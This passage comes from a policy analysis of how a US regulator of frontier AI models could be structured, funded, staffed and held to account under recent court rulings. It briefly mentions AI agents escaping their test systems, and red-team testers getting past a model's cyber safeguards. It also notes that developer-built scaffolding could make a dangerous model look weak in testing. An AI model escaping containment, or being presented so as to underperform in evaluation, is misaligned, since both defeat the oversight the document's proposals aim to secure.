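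Horse racing was a harder test because Congress let a private authority write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that lacked the power to rewrite them. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, objected to this. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules, and *The Fifth Circuit's Holding in National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association* (2025) treats this as the important difference between the two laws. Congress then gave the FTC the same power, and a trial court accepted the change.

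But in 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement part of the law, because the authority could investigate, search, fine and seek court orders "all without the FTC's say-so". The Sixth Circuit had upheld the law, and the dispute may return to the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court has said that private bodies can assist as long as federal officials keep "decision-making authority", in the words of the Congressional Research Service (2026).

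Congress could satisfy even the stricter court by letting the supervising agency change any rule or test, and by requiring an official's approval before the private body compels anyone to produce documents or imposes a fine. Blocking a model's release is more difficult, because the developer would lose sales while it waited for the agency's review. Congress could solve this by requiring in the statute that developers wait 30 days before releasing any frontier model. The private body would test the model during that time and send its findings to the agency, where an official would decide whether to extend the wait, so the private body would not impose any delay itself.

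### Fines and juries

The SEC fined a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, and his firm $300,000 for securities fraud after a hearing before one of its own judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that they had a right to a jury because the claim closely resembled a traditional fraud lawsuit and the fine was meant to punish.

The ruling does not clearly cover every fine. In 1977 the Court allowed the government to fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury, because Congress had created a new kind of duty that ordinary lawsuits did not cover. A fine for failing to report an escaped AI agent might fit that older case, but lying to an evaluator looks much more like fraud, so a fine for that would more likely require a jury.

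The safest course is to require the agency to sue for fines in an ordinary federal court, where the developer can ask for a jury. This is slower, and jurors would have to follow expert evidence about model tests. But delay matters less for fines than for other powers, because a fine does not take a dangerous model offline. The agency could still use its own hearings for orders to correct or suspend a model, since those orders aim to prevent harm rather than punish.

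### The president's power to dismiss regulators

Many proposals for an AI agency assume that Congress can protect its leaders from political pressure. For 90 years, Congress could do this by barring the president from dismissing commission members without a good reason.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, including Rebecca Slaughter, because keeping them was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The statute allowed him to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six U.S. Supreme Court justices held this restriction unconstitutional and overruled the 1935 precedent that had upheld it. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf.

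The Court considered the FTC's work executive because the agency writes binding rules, decides cases in its own hearings, and sues companies in federal court. Any AI regulator able to stop a model would have at least one of these powers. The dissenting justices argued that the decision would also let the president dismiss the heads of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, according to DLA Piper (2026).

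The majority argued that under this arrangement voters know whom to blame when a regulator uses its power badly. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about how much power it gives the president. He wrote that a business out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, but perhaps not also a new rule from a second and a hearing at a third. AI developers already depend on several federal agencies for export licences, merger approvals and government contracts, so they have reason to share his concern.

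On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, voting 5–4 to uphold its governors' protection from removal. The majority relied on the first two national banks, which the founding generation had kept at a distance from politics, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). An AI regulator has no obvious precedent from the 1790s. The Court also left open the position of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and noted that some offices have no executive power. It contrasted the power to sue with work "of an investigative and informative nature" that helps Congress to legislate.

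Congress might use that last distinction to split the job between a testing body, which would examine models and publish its findings but give no orders, and a cabinet department, which could act on those findings. The president could dismiss the head of the department, but Congress would have a reasonable argument for protecting the testers from dismissal. In June 2026 such a body could have published its own view of Fable 5's safeguards, whatever the commerce secretary decided. The argument for protecting the testers would be weaker if they could force a company to hand over a model, so they might have to ask the department to make that demand.

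Congress can also make it harder for a president to use an agency alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote. If an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needed four votes to block a model, at least one opposition member would have to agree.

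But the president could dismiss both opposition members and leave their seats empty, and then the commission could not act. That would block every new model if developers needed the commission's approval before release, and allow every new model if they could release models unless it objected. The statute should therefore name an official who takes over when the commission cannot vote.

Using a private overseer does not avoid the problem. A court may treat the overseer as part of the government if the government controls it closely, and its leaders may then be open to dismissal. With little government control, the overseer conflicts with the rule on private delegation. Either way, the final decision to stop a model is likely to rest with someone the president can dismiss. The trustee in the special-share idea would face the same risk if the president appointed the trustee and a federal law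 let the trustee delay a release.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

Developers could also argue that a rule on releasing models restricts expression, because people write a model's code and read its answers. An order against release would block both before they reach the public. American courts call an order that blocks expression in advance a prior restraint, and they rarely allow one.

Rulings on ordinary software help both sides. In 1999 an appeals panel in California held that the source code of an encryption program was speech, and that export rules requiring a licence to publish it were an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide it. A second appeals court agreed in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code. But in 2001 a third upheld an order against posting a program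 that unlocked DVDs, because the order concerned what the program did, not what it expressed.

A rule of that kind has to pass an easier test. It must serve an important public purpose and not restrict substantially more speech than it needs to. The Supreme Court applied this test in 2025 when it upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, although about 170 million Americans used the app. The government was concerned about China collecting users' data, not about what they posted.

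There is less law on chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide proceed, and declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Other judges do not have to follow that ruling.

The government's case would be strongest for a model that breaks into computer networks by itself, because breaking in is an act rather than speech. It would be weaker for a model that explains how to grow a dangerous virus, since the harm comes from what the words tell the reader, as it would with a book. The government could still win, as it did in 2010, when the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving even expert advice to terrorist groups under a more demanding test than the one it uses for laws aimed at conduct.

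Congress can improve the agency's chances of surviving a First Amendment challenge by tying its power to what a model enables people to do, and by forbidding it to consider the opinions a model expresses. Speed also matters, because in 1965 the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves and prove their case there. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer bring constitutional claims against an emergency order immediately, but the developer, rather than the agency, has to start the lawsuit.

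Reporting duties carry less legal risk, but courts can still block them. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to explain how they defined categories such as hate speech. A duty to report that a model escaped its test system should be easier to defend, because it requires a company to disclose a fact rather than give an opinion on a political controversy.

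### A power to "prevent unreasonable risk"

Suppose Congress tells a new agency to "prevent unreasonable risk" from AI and adds little else. The agency's testers get past a new model's cyber safeguards in eight of 100 attempts, and the agency orders the developer not to release it. The developer sues and asks the court to suspend the order while the case continues.

The company would first argue that Congress never mentioned blocking a release. The law's word "prevent" could mean writing safety standards or issuing warnings, and Congress normally spells out a power to keep a product worth billions off the market. The agency could fairly answer that stopping a release is an ordinary way to prevent a risk, and that it is relying on a new law, not finding a hidden power in an old one. The judge would decide the question without deferring to the agency, and could rule either way.

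The developer would then challenge the agency's reading of "unreasonable". *Loper Bright* gives the agency some room to interpret the word, but the agency still has to explain why eight successes in 100 are too many. If models already on sale do no better, as Anthropic argued in June, the order may look arbitrary. The developer could also argue that no rule had specified what score it had to reach.

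The Environmental Protection Agency lost a similar case. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned most asbestos products under a law on chemicals that pose an "unreasonable risk". Two years later an appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. The law required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" adequate remedy until Congress removed that phrase in 2016.

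Better wording would answer most of the developer's arguments in advance:

| The developer's argument | Wording that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Congress did not let the agency block a release | The agency "may suspend the release of a covered model by written order" |
| The risk is not unreasonable | It may do so if it finds that the model, with its safeguards on, "would substantially help a person to disable critical infrastructure" |
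| Nobody told the developer what standard to meet | "Substantially help" has the meaning "that the agency defines by rule" |
| The order could last indefinitely | The order ends "after 60 days unless a court extends it" |
| The agency dislikes the model's answers | The agency "may not consider the opinions that a model expresses" |

Under this version, the two sides would argue mainly about evidence. The developer might show that the testers were elite hackers whom few criminals could match, and the agency might reply that two of them had no training. Courts are lenient with agencies on such questions, so the agency would probably win if it had kept careful records, but it would probably lose if it offered only verbal evidence, which is all Anthropic was given in June.

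Exact wording in a law also limits the agency. If the law covered only attacks on infrastructure, the agency could not stop a model that could design a biological virus. Congress could list several dangers and let the agency add others through public rulemaking, though a long list would bring back some of the uncertainty that exact wording reduces.

### Federal and state law

If a court suspended the agency's order for a year, state law would be the main protection left, unless Congress had already preempted it (overridden it with federal law).

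In an executive order of 11 December 2025, Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it found onerous. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with onerous laws. The order included a request for a federal law to replace state rules, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

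A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with a federal statute or with the Constitution. Arguments based on interstate commerce became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms it affected were in other states.

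Congress could displace state law directly, but it has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act proposed three years of preemption, whereas the outline of the SAFE AI Act would set a federal minimum and let states go further. For example, if federal law required developers to report an incident within 72 hours and a state required it within 24, the state's deadline would still apply under a federal minimum but not under full preemption.

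The timing could matter as much as the choice between them. Suppose Congress passed a three-year preemption in March 2027 that took effect immediately. The new agency might get its first director that autumn, publish final rules at the end of 2028 and, after a lawsuit, begin enforcing them in mid-2029. Developers would have no state or federal duties for more than two of the three years, and California would stop receiving incident reports on the first day.

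Supporters of preemption argue that without it, the strictest state can in effect set the rule for the whole country, including for people who cannot vote there, because a developer offers the same model everywhere. They add that each new state law brings its own definitions, forms and deadlines, and that a small company has fewer lawyers to deal with them.

This burden is modest so far. A company that meets New York's deadline for incident reports will usually meet California's longer one too, and these laws apply mainly to large developers. The case for a single national rule would be much stronger if states began to test and approve models, because one state might demand a change to a safeguard that another had approved.

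The president cannot dismiss the head of a state AI office, because *Slaughter* concerns federal officers. Congress can no longer give a federal commission the same protection. A governor might dismiss the head of a state office, but a developer's allies in Washington would have less influence over that decision.

Congress could reserve the testing and suspension of models for the federal agency and leave state reporting laws in place until the agency's reporting system was working. It took a similar approach to chemicals in its 2016 amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act, which generally preempt new state restrictions on a chemical once the federal government acts on it. An AI law could add that state duties return automatically if a court suspends the federal rules or the commission has too few members to vote.

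## Money and staff

An overseer's budget limits how many AI models it can examine, and whoever provides the money can use it to put pressure on the overseer. A federal agency with the sole power to test models would need enough staff to do the work. CAISI, the obvious candidate for that role, received $10 million from Congress for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

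### Budgets in Washington, London and Brussels

The Washington think tank IFP puts CAISI's real budget at about $15 million, counting a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that is spread over two years. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the unit, able to run basic tests and write basic standards, would need $26 million a year. Doing everything in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan would cost at least $84 million.

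The administration's 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Gates and Szakal work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million.

A House bill to give CAISI a basis in law would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that the unit would probably need close to $100 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that the House Appropriations Committee caps other committees' bills at $20 million. The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to supply the money each year.

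Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of the British budget. The two ratios are consistent if Transformer counted the loan, and both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, the government department it belongs to. IFP calculates that CAISI would have $850 million a year if the United States spent the same fraction of its government budget on testing AI as Britain does.

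The European Commission's AI Office began in 2024 with about €46.5 million and reported more than 125 staff in 2025. Only some of its staff supervise frontier models, because the office also promotes AI research and European industry, so comparing its totals with the British institute's overstates its capacity for supervision. It has the strongest legal powers of the three bodies and must enforce a large statute as well as test models.

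The extra British money seems to produce results. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The evidence is imperfect because the companies wrote the documents and CAISI may have reported some findings only to the government.

### CAISI's directors in 2026

In 2026 CAISI had problems with leadership as well as money. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had recently worked at Anthropic, to run it. The White House removed him four days into the job. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The department then named Chris Fall instead. A spokesman said Fall would bring "scientific leadership" (*Trump Admin Changes Plan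 to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, The Daily Signal, 2026).

Fall resigned in July after about three months. Kahn reported that nobody had given a reason, but Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced Fall out too. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, and CAISI still had no permanent head in early November.

By then it was called CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its work as voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for national security risks, and assessments of foreign models. It also has to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which is awkward because its own tests might justify regulation.

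Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought the move could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Both could happen, since an administration is more likely to fund a testing body whose conclusions it controls.

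Transformer says that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. In July, however, CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. An engineer deciding whether to leave an AI company for CAISI would still have to consider who would be in charge when she arrived and whether anyone would read her work.

### Competing with AI companies for staff

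A specialist who left an AI company for government would take a large pay cut. IFP budgets for a salary of $195,200 for each specialist, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, or about $350,000 with overheads. The *Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, nearly eight times that salary. Kratsios told the House hearing that testers could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty" of a few years in government.

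Britain's institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, roughly the same as the American salary. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concludes that the institute has still been effective at bringing top technical people into government. One likely attraction is the chance to test the strongest models before almost anyone else. But the institute has no legal right to see these models and depends on the companies' goodwill, so it could lose staff as well as information if it lost access.

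Congress could also pay testers more. It already lets the SEC and the federal banking regulators set salaries above the ordinary scale, and NIST has a few senior scientific posts that pay more than the normal maximum. Neither would match a share in a fast-growing company, but an overseer only needs enough experienced people to lead teams and recognise a bad test. Some of them will leave. Paul Christiano, whom Transformer identified in the summer as CAISI's head of AI safety, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September.

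### How many testers a 30-day review needs

Suppose, for illustration, that developers release 20 frontier models a year and each needs a 30-day review. On an average day, about 1.6 reviews would be under way (20 × 30 ÷ 365). If each review needs 25 specialists, the overseer would need about 41. At IFP's figure of $350,000 each, they would cost about $14 million a year.

The average of 1.6 models under test is misleading, because the number would vary from day to day. If five releases coincided, the overseer would need 125 specialists, at a cost of about $44 million. If releases fell at random, five or more reviews would overlap on about nine or ten days a year. Three or more would overlap on nearly a quarter of all days, and an overseer with 50 specialists, enough for two teams, would then fall behind. Real releases probably cluster more than this, because companies have a reason to launch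 a model when a rival has just launched one.

A legislature could pay for 125 specialists and have most of them write new tests between reviews. A cheaper option is to employ about 75 and borrow the rest from national laboratories or licensed evaluators when several models need review at the same time. Borrowed staff would need security clearances and training in advance, since a 30-day review leaves no time for either.

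The rule for missed deadlines determines who is harmed when the overseer has too few staff. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so a small budget would lead to the release of untested models. If developers instead had to wait for approval, a small budget would delay releases, and developers would lobby for a bigger one. A legislature that wanted well-staffed testing might therefore prefer to require approval, provided that it also limited how long an extension could last.

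### Five sources of money

| Source | Who gains a hold over the overseer | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriations | Legislators and the president's budget office | Flat budgets, shutdowns and conditions on spending |
| User fees | The companies that apply for reviews | Deadlines agreed with the industry |
| A levy on the industry | The largest payers | Threats to leave, and pressure for lighter rules |
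| An endowment | The donor at first, then whoever manages the money | Conditions on the gift, and cuts when markets fall |
| Public shareholdings | The companies whose shares supply the income | Lower income after the overseer stops a profitable model |

**Yearly appropriations** keep an overseer answerable to elected politicians, who can cut its budget if it behaves badly. They can also cut it because a donor complained, or neglect it. CAISI's budget stayed at $10 million while the models it tested went from writing passable code to breaking into computer networks. If Congress misses its budget deadline, much of the government shuts down, as it did for 43 days in autumn 2025. AI developers could keep releasing models during a shutdown.

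**User fees** are payments for a particular service, such as reviewing an application. The FDA is the best-studied example. In the 2024 fiscal year, fees from companies covered slightly under half of its budget of about $7.2 billion, and about two-thirds of the budget for its work on medicines for people. A company now pays about $4.7 million to submit a new drug that needs clinical data, whether or not the FDA approves it. If fees on 20 AI releases a year covered the $84 million in IFP's estimate, each would be $4.2 million, a trivial expense for OpenAI but a serious one for a new company. The FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first application, and an AI agency could do the same.

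Congress introduced the drug fees in 1992 because reviews were too slow. The agency hired more reviewers and accepted target dates for its decisions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. About 3.5% of new drugs approved in the first eight years of the fees later left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3.1% in the eight years before.

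The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster FDA approval of drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn had led to the loss of at most 56,000. But also in 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems afterwards than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the Carpenter team's data. If the team was right, the deadlines did more harm than the fees. Fees and deadlines were introduced together because companies wanted faster reviews in return for paying, and every five years the FDA negotiates new targets with the industry before Congress renews the fees. An AI law could require companies to pay fees but leave deadlines entirely to Congress.

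An agency that collects fees still depends on Congress. During the 2025 shutdown, the FDA could continue some reviews with fees it had already collected, but it could not accept new drug applications that required a fee.

**A levy** charges every company in an industry, whether or not it asks for a review that year. FINRA raises well over $1 billion a year from levies and related charges, based on things like a firm's revenue, staff numbers and trading. It also keeps the fines it imposes, though it accounts for them separately and does not use them to set staff pay. An AI body should go further and send its fines to the Treasury, so that nobody could accuse it of fining developers to balance its books. Kahn expects the White House to like the industry funding in Hassabis's plan, because taxpayers would pay nothing.

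A levy suits AI better than a fee for each release. A developer can avoid release fees by launching fewer models or by calling a large change a minor update, and it pays nothing for a dangerous model that it uses only internally. The levy's main weakness is that it depends on a few very large payers.

**An endowment** is a sum that an organisation invests so that it can live on the returns. At a cautious 4% a year, an overseer that needed $84 million annually would require an endowment of $2.1 billion. Nobody could then threaten its budget, either to deter it from brave decisions or to correct it if it became lazy. The form of the initial gift would also matter, because if an AI company gave its own shares, the overseer would lose money each time it published bad news about that company.

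**Income from public shareholdings** creates the same conflict permanently. Sanders's proposed wealth fund could pay for an overseer, but fast-growing AI companies seldom pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares. The overseer's budget would then rise and fall with the share prices of the companies it supervised. A legislature that wants to use such a fund should pay the fund's income into the general budget and give the overseer a fixed amount.

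### Budgets outside the yearly process

An agency doesn't need Congress to approve its budget each year if a permanent law gives it a source of income. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, draws money from the Federal Reserve's earnings. The bureau's director decides how much it reasonably needs, up to a legal maximum. Lenders argued that this arrangement violated the Constitution's rule that the government may spend money only after Congress appropriates it.

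In *CFPB v. CFSA* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument 7–2. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that authorises spending from a named source of public money for stated purposes, and that it need not expire after a year. Congress could therefore give an AI agency permanent funding, such as a levy, if the statute named the source and the purposes.

But this protection proved limited. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money for the next quarter. In July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could request by nearly half. Permanent funding had spared the bureau a yearly vote in Congress, but it had also let the president's appointee cut off new money by not requesting any. An AI statute should set a minimum payment that the agency receives automatically. After *Slaughter*,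 this is one of the few protections against the president that Congress can still offer.

The second ruling, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, poorer households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telephone companies must pay a share of their interstate and international revenue into the fund, which is worth more than $8 billion a year. A private non-profit company estimates how much the fund will need, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the rate. The challengers argued that Congress had given away its power to tax, first to the FCC and then to a private body.

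The Supreme Court upheld the programme by six votes to three. The statute specifies what the money is for and requires contributions to be "sufficient". The majority read that word as setting a maximum as well as a minimum, because the FCC may not collect more than the programme needs. Congress did not have to state the maximum in dollars. The private company could do the calculations because it only advised the FCC, which made the final decision.

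An AI standards body could be funded in the same way. Congress would list its tasks, such as testing every frontier model within 30 days, and require a levy large enough to pay for them. The body would propose a budget each year, and a public agency would approve or change it before anyone had to pay. An ordinary agency could also be funded this way, since Congress already lets several financial regulators operate on money from outside annual appropriations.

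### The warning from credit ratings

The Council on Foreign Relations article compares developers that pay for their own evaluation with companies that pay for their own credit ratings. A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Until the early 1970s, investors generally bought the ratings. Then the agencies began charging the companies and banks that issued the bonds, and an issuer that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another.

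The public lost trust in the issuer-pays model of credit rating during the 2008 financial crisis. A federal inquiry found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Fees were only part of the reason, since the agencies also relied on poor forecasts of house prices. Better evidence about the fees comes from the early 1970s, when Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Moody's ratings were higher on average. Standard & Poor's ratings rose to match after it began charging issuers in 1974.

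Ball's competing certifiers could lose customers by giving unfavourable results, and so could the outside evaluators that the largest developers would hire under the FRONTIER Act. A single body funded by a compulsory levy would not face this risk. Licensing evaluators would discourage the worst behaviour, but an evaluator that wanted its contract renewed would still have an incentive to be lenient. The agency could remove most of that incentive by choosing the evaluator for each developer and paying it from a common levy. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a similar system for credit ratings, but the commission never adopted one.

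The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes separating the structure and funding of three jobs. Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Industry would fund shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. A separate organisation with its own budget would handle evaluation.

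Under this division, public money pays for developing tests and standards, where influence would do the most lasting damage. A lenient standard passes every model that meets it, not just the one bad model that a lenient evaluator might pass. IFP estimates that developing the tests and standards would cost $24.6 million a year, before computing, contracts and support staff. That is less than the administration requested for CAISI in 2027. A levy on developers could pay for running the tests and monitoring the industry, which IFP estimates would cost another $13.7 million.

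Standards and equipment are hard to separate. IFP points out that a model's performance increasingly depends on its "scaffolding", the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. If developers paid for and designed that software, they could make a dangerous model look weak without changing the standard. Public bodies should at least be able to inspect and change the software. One solution is Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including some in the United States.

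### Dividing a levy among five developers

The next example is also an illustration. An overseer needs $200 million a year from five developers, whose combined revenue is $100 billion.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $40 million | $100 million |
| B | $30 billion | $40 million | $60 million |
| C | $15 billion | $40 million | $30 million |
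| D | $4 billion | $40 million | $8 million |
| E | $1 billion | $40 million | $2 million |

Splitting the overseer's budget equally among the companies would take 4% of E's revenue but only 0.08% of A's, and might drive E out of frontier AI development. Charging in proportion to revenue would take 0.2% of each company's revenue, which is fairer, but the overseer would then depend on A for half its income.

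If A withdrew, the overseer would lose $40 million under equal shares or $100 million under shares by revenue. At $350,000 each, those sums would pay for about 114 and 285 specialists respectively. To restore the budget, each remaining developer would have to pay $50 million under equal shares, or twice its previous rate under shares by revenue. They would probably ask for a smaller overseer instead. A might influence the staff without leaving, because they would all know how much money its departure would take away when they decided whether to hold back its next model.

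A compulsory levy removes most of this threat, since A could escape it only by giving up its American business. But A's revenue could collapse, or it could merge with a rival and bargain as a larger company. The law could base each year's levy on the previous year's revenue, so that a departing company still owed a final payment. It could also let the overseer build up a reserve worth a year's spending, and cap any one company's share at 30% of the budget. A would then pay $60 million, and Congress would have to cover the remaining $40 million, which is four times what it gave CAISI in 2026.

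## How an overseer is held to account

A secure budget protects an overseer from threats, but it also makes a lazy or biased overseer harder to correct. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an official or organisation must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the official or organisation may face consequences.

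This definition excludes transparency and public consultation, which people often call accountability. If CAISI published its test results, it would be transparent, but it would be accountable only if someone could demand to know why it had skipped a test. Consulting the public before a decision is also different, because the overseer hasn't yet done anything to answer for.

To assess an overseer, a designer can ask to whom it answers, for what, on what information, and with what consequence.

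| Overseer | To whom | For what | On what information | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | Courts, if a beneficiary, an attorney general or a named enforcer sues | Loyalty to the beneficiaries or the stated purpose | The trust's accounts and records | A court order, repayment or removal |
| Agency | The legislature, courts and an inspector general | Proper use of the powers in its statute | Testimony, audits, public comments and the written record of a decision | A smaller budget, a new law, or a court ruling that cancels the decision |
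| Self-regulatory organisation | Its supervising agency, then the courts | Enforcing the approved rules | The agency's inspections and the record of each case | Rewritten rules, reversed penalties or loss of its official status |

The "for what" column is the hardest to fill in for AI. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that legislators can see for themselves whether a central bank has met its inflation target, then question its leaders and replace them. An AI overseer has no such number, and a year without a catastrophe may only mean it was lucky. A legislature could instead ask how many frontier models the overseer tested before release, how long each test took, and how many serious flaws outsiders found in models it had cleared.

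An inspector general works inside a US government department, investigates waste and misconduct there, and reports to both the department's head and Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. An AI agency therefore also needs a watchdog outside the executive branch, such as the Government Accountability Office.

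A self-regulatory organisation can be held to account in fewer ways than a federal agency. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records, does not cover FINRA, and courts have protected FINRA from lawsuits for damages over its regulatory work. An investor who lost her savings because FINRA ignored a bad broker could complain to the SEC but could not make FINRA pay. Congress could at least extend the records law to an AI standards body.

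### A beneficiary without the right to sue

Mary Katherine Axtell, who died in 1960, left a Missouri farm in trust to become a ranch where children could stay and learn about farm life. She also left money to educate capable local children. Several families sued the trust company, alleging that it had never opened the ranch or paid for anyone's education. In *State ex rel. Nixon v. Hutcherson* (2003), the Supreme Court of Missouri ended their claims without deciding whether the allegations were true. The court held that only the attorney general, or someone with a "special interest", may enforce a charitable trust.

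The court gave two reasons. The families said they represented at least 6,000 people, and if each of those people could sue, the trustee might spend all its time in court. Also, no particular child could prove that the trustee would have chosen her. Both reasons are even stronger for a trust that is supposed to benefit humanity.

The rule works only if the attorney general pays attention. In the Axtell case, he joined the trust company in asking the court to dismiss the families' claims. Church Law & Tax's *Enforcement of Charitable Trusts* quotes a court's admission that attorneys general have so many duties that their supervision of charities is "necessarily sporadic".

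Attorneys general can be effective in a prominent case. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and negotiation before OpenAI made concessions. But Bonta declined to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and Musk lost because he had sued too late. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes that the verdict left open whether a donor to a non-profit AI laboratory can sue over its conversion into a business.

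Some courts allow a few other people to sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, California's highest court let a minority of a charity's trustees sue the majority. A dissenting trustee of an AI company could be a useful plaintiff, because she would know what the others had done.

Under the Missouri court's test for a special interest, a person can sue if the trust entitles her to a benefit that the general public does not receive. The drafters of a trust for an AI developer could also use this test, for example by entitling hospitals and power companies to a warning within 24 hours if a model breaks into their systems. A hospital that received no warning would then have a good argument that it could sue, although an ordinary patient still could not sue.

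Agencies raise a similar problem. A developer can sue an agency that blocks its model, because it has clearly lost money. Someone who thinks the agency approved a dangerous model usually cannot sue, because federal courts require plaintiffs to show that they were concretely injured themselves. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled that a group of doctors could not challenge FDA decisions that had made an abortion pill easier to get, because the decisions had not injured them. An AI agency would therefore have to defend its refusals in court far more often than its approvals, which might make it too willing to approve models.

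### Capture by industry

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer serves the companies it supervises, or a political patron, instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of capture by industry in 1971. Suppose a weak rule saves one AI developer $500 million and costs each of 340 million Americans $2. The developer can afford hundreds of lobbyists, but nobody else will hire one over $2, even though the public loses $680 million in total.

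Staff may also become lenient without any lobbying. They learn about models mainly from developers' engineers, and some hope to work for those developers later. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them. The extra patents tended to be of lower quality.

Other studies of regulators' later careers are more reassuring. In 2015 Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who went on to private law firms had generally been tougher in their SEC cases, perhaps because winning a hard case impresses future employers. They also found signs of leniency in a minority of the lawyers. The patent examiners' future employers were companies seeking patents from them, whereas most of the SEC lawyers went to firms that sell legal skill. AI testers look more like the patent examiners, because the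 companies most likely to hire them are those whose models they test.

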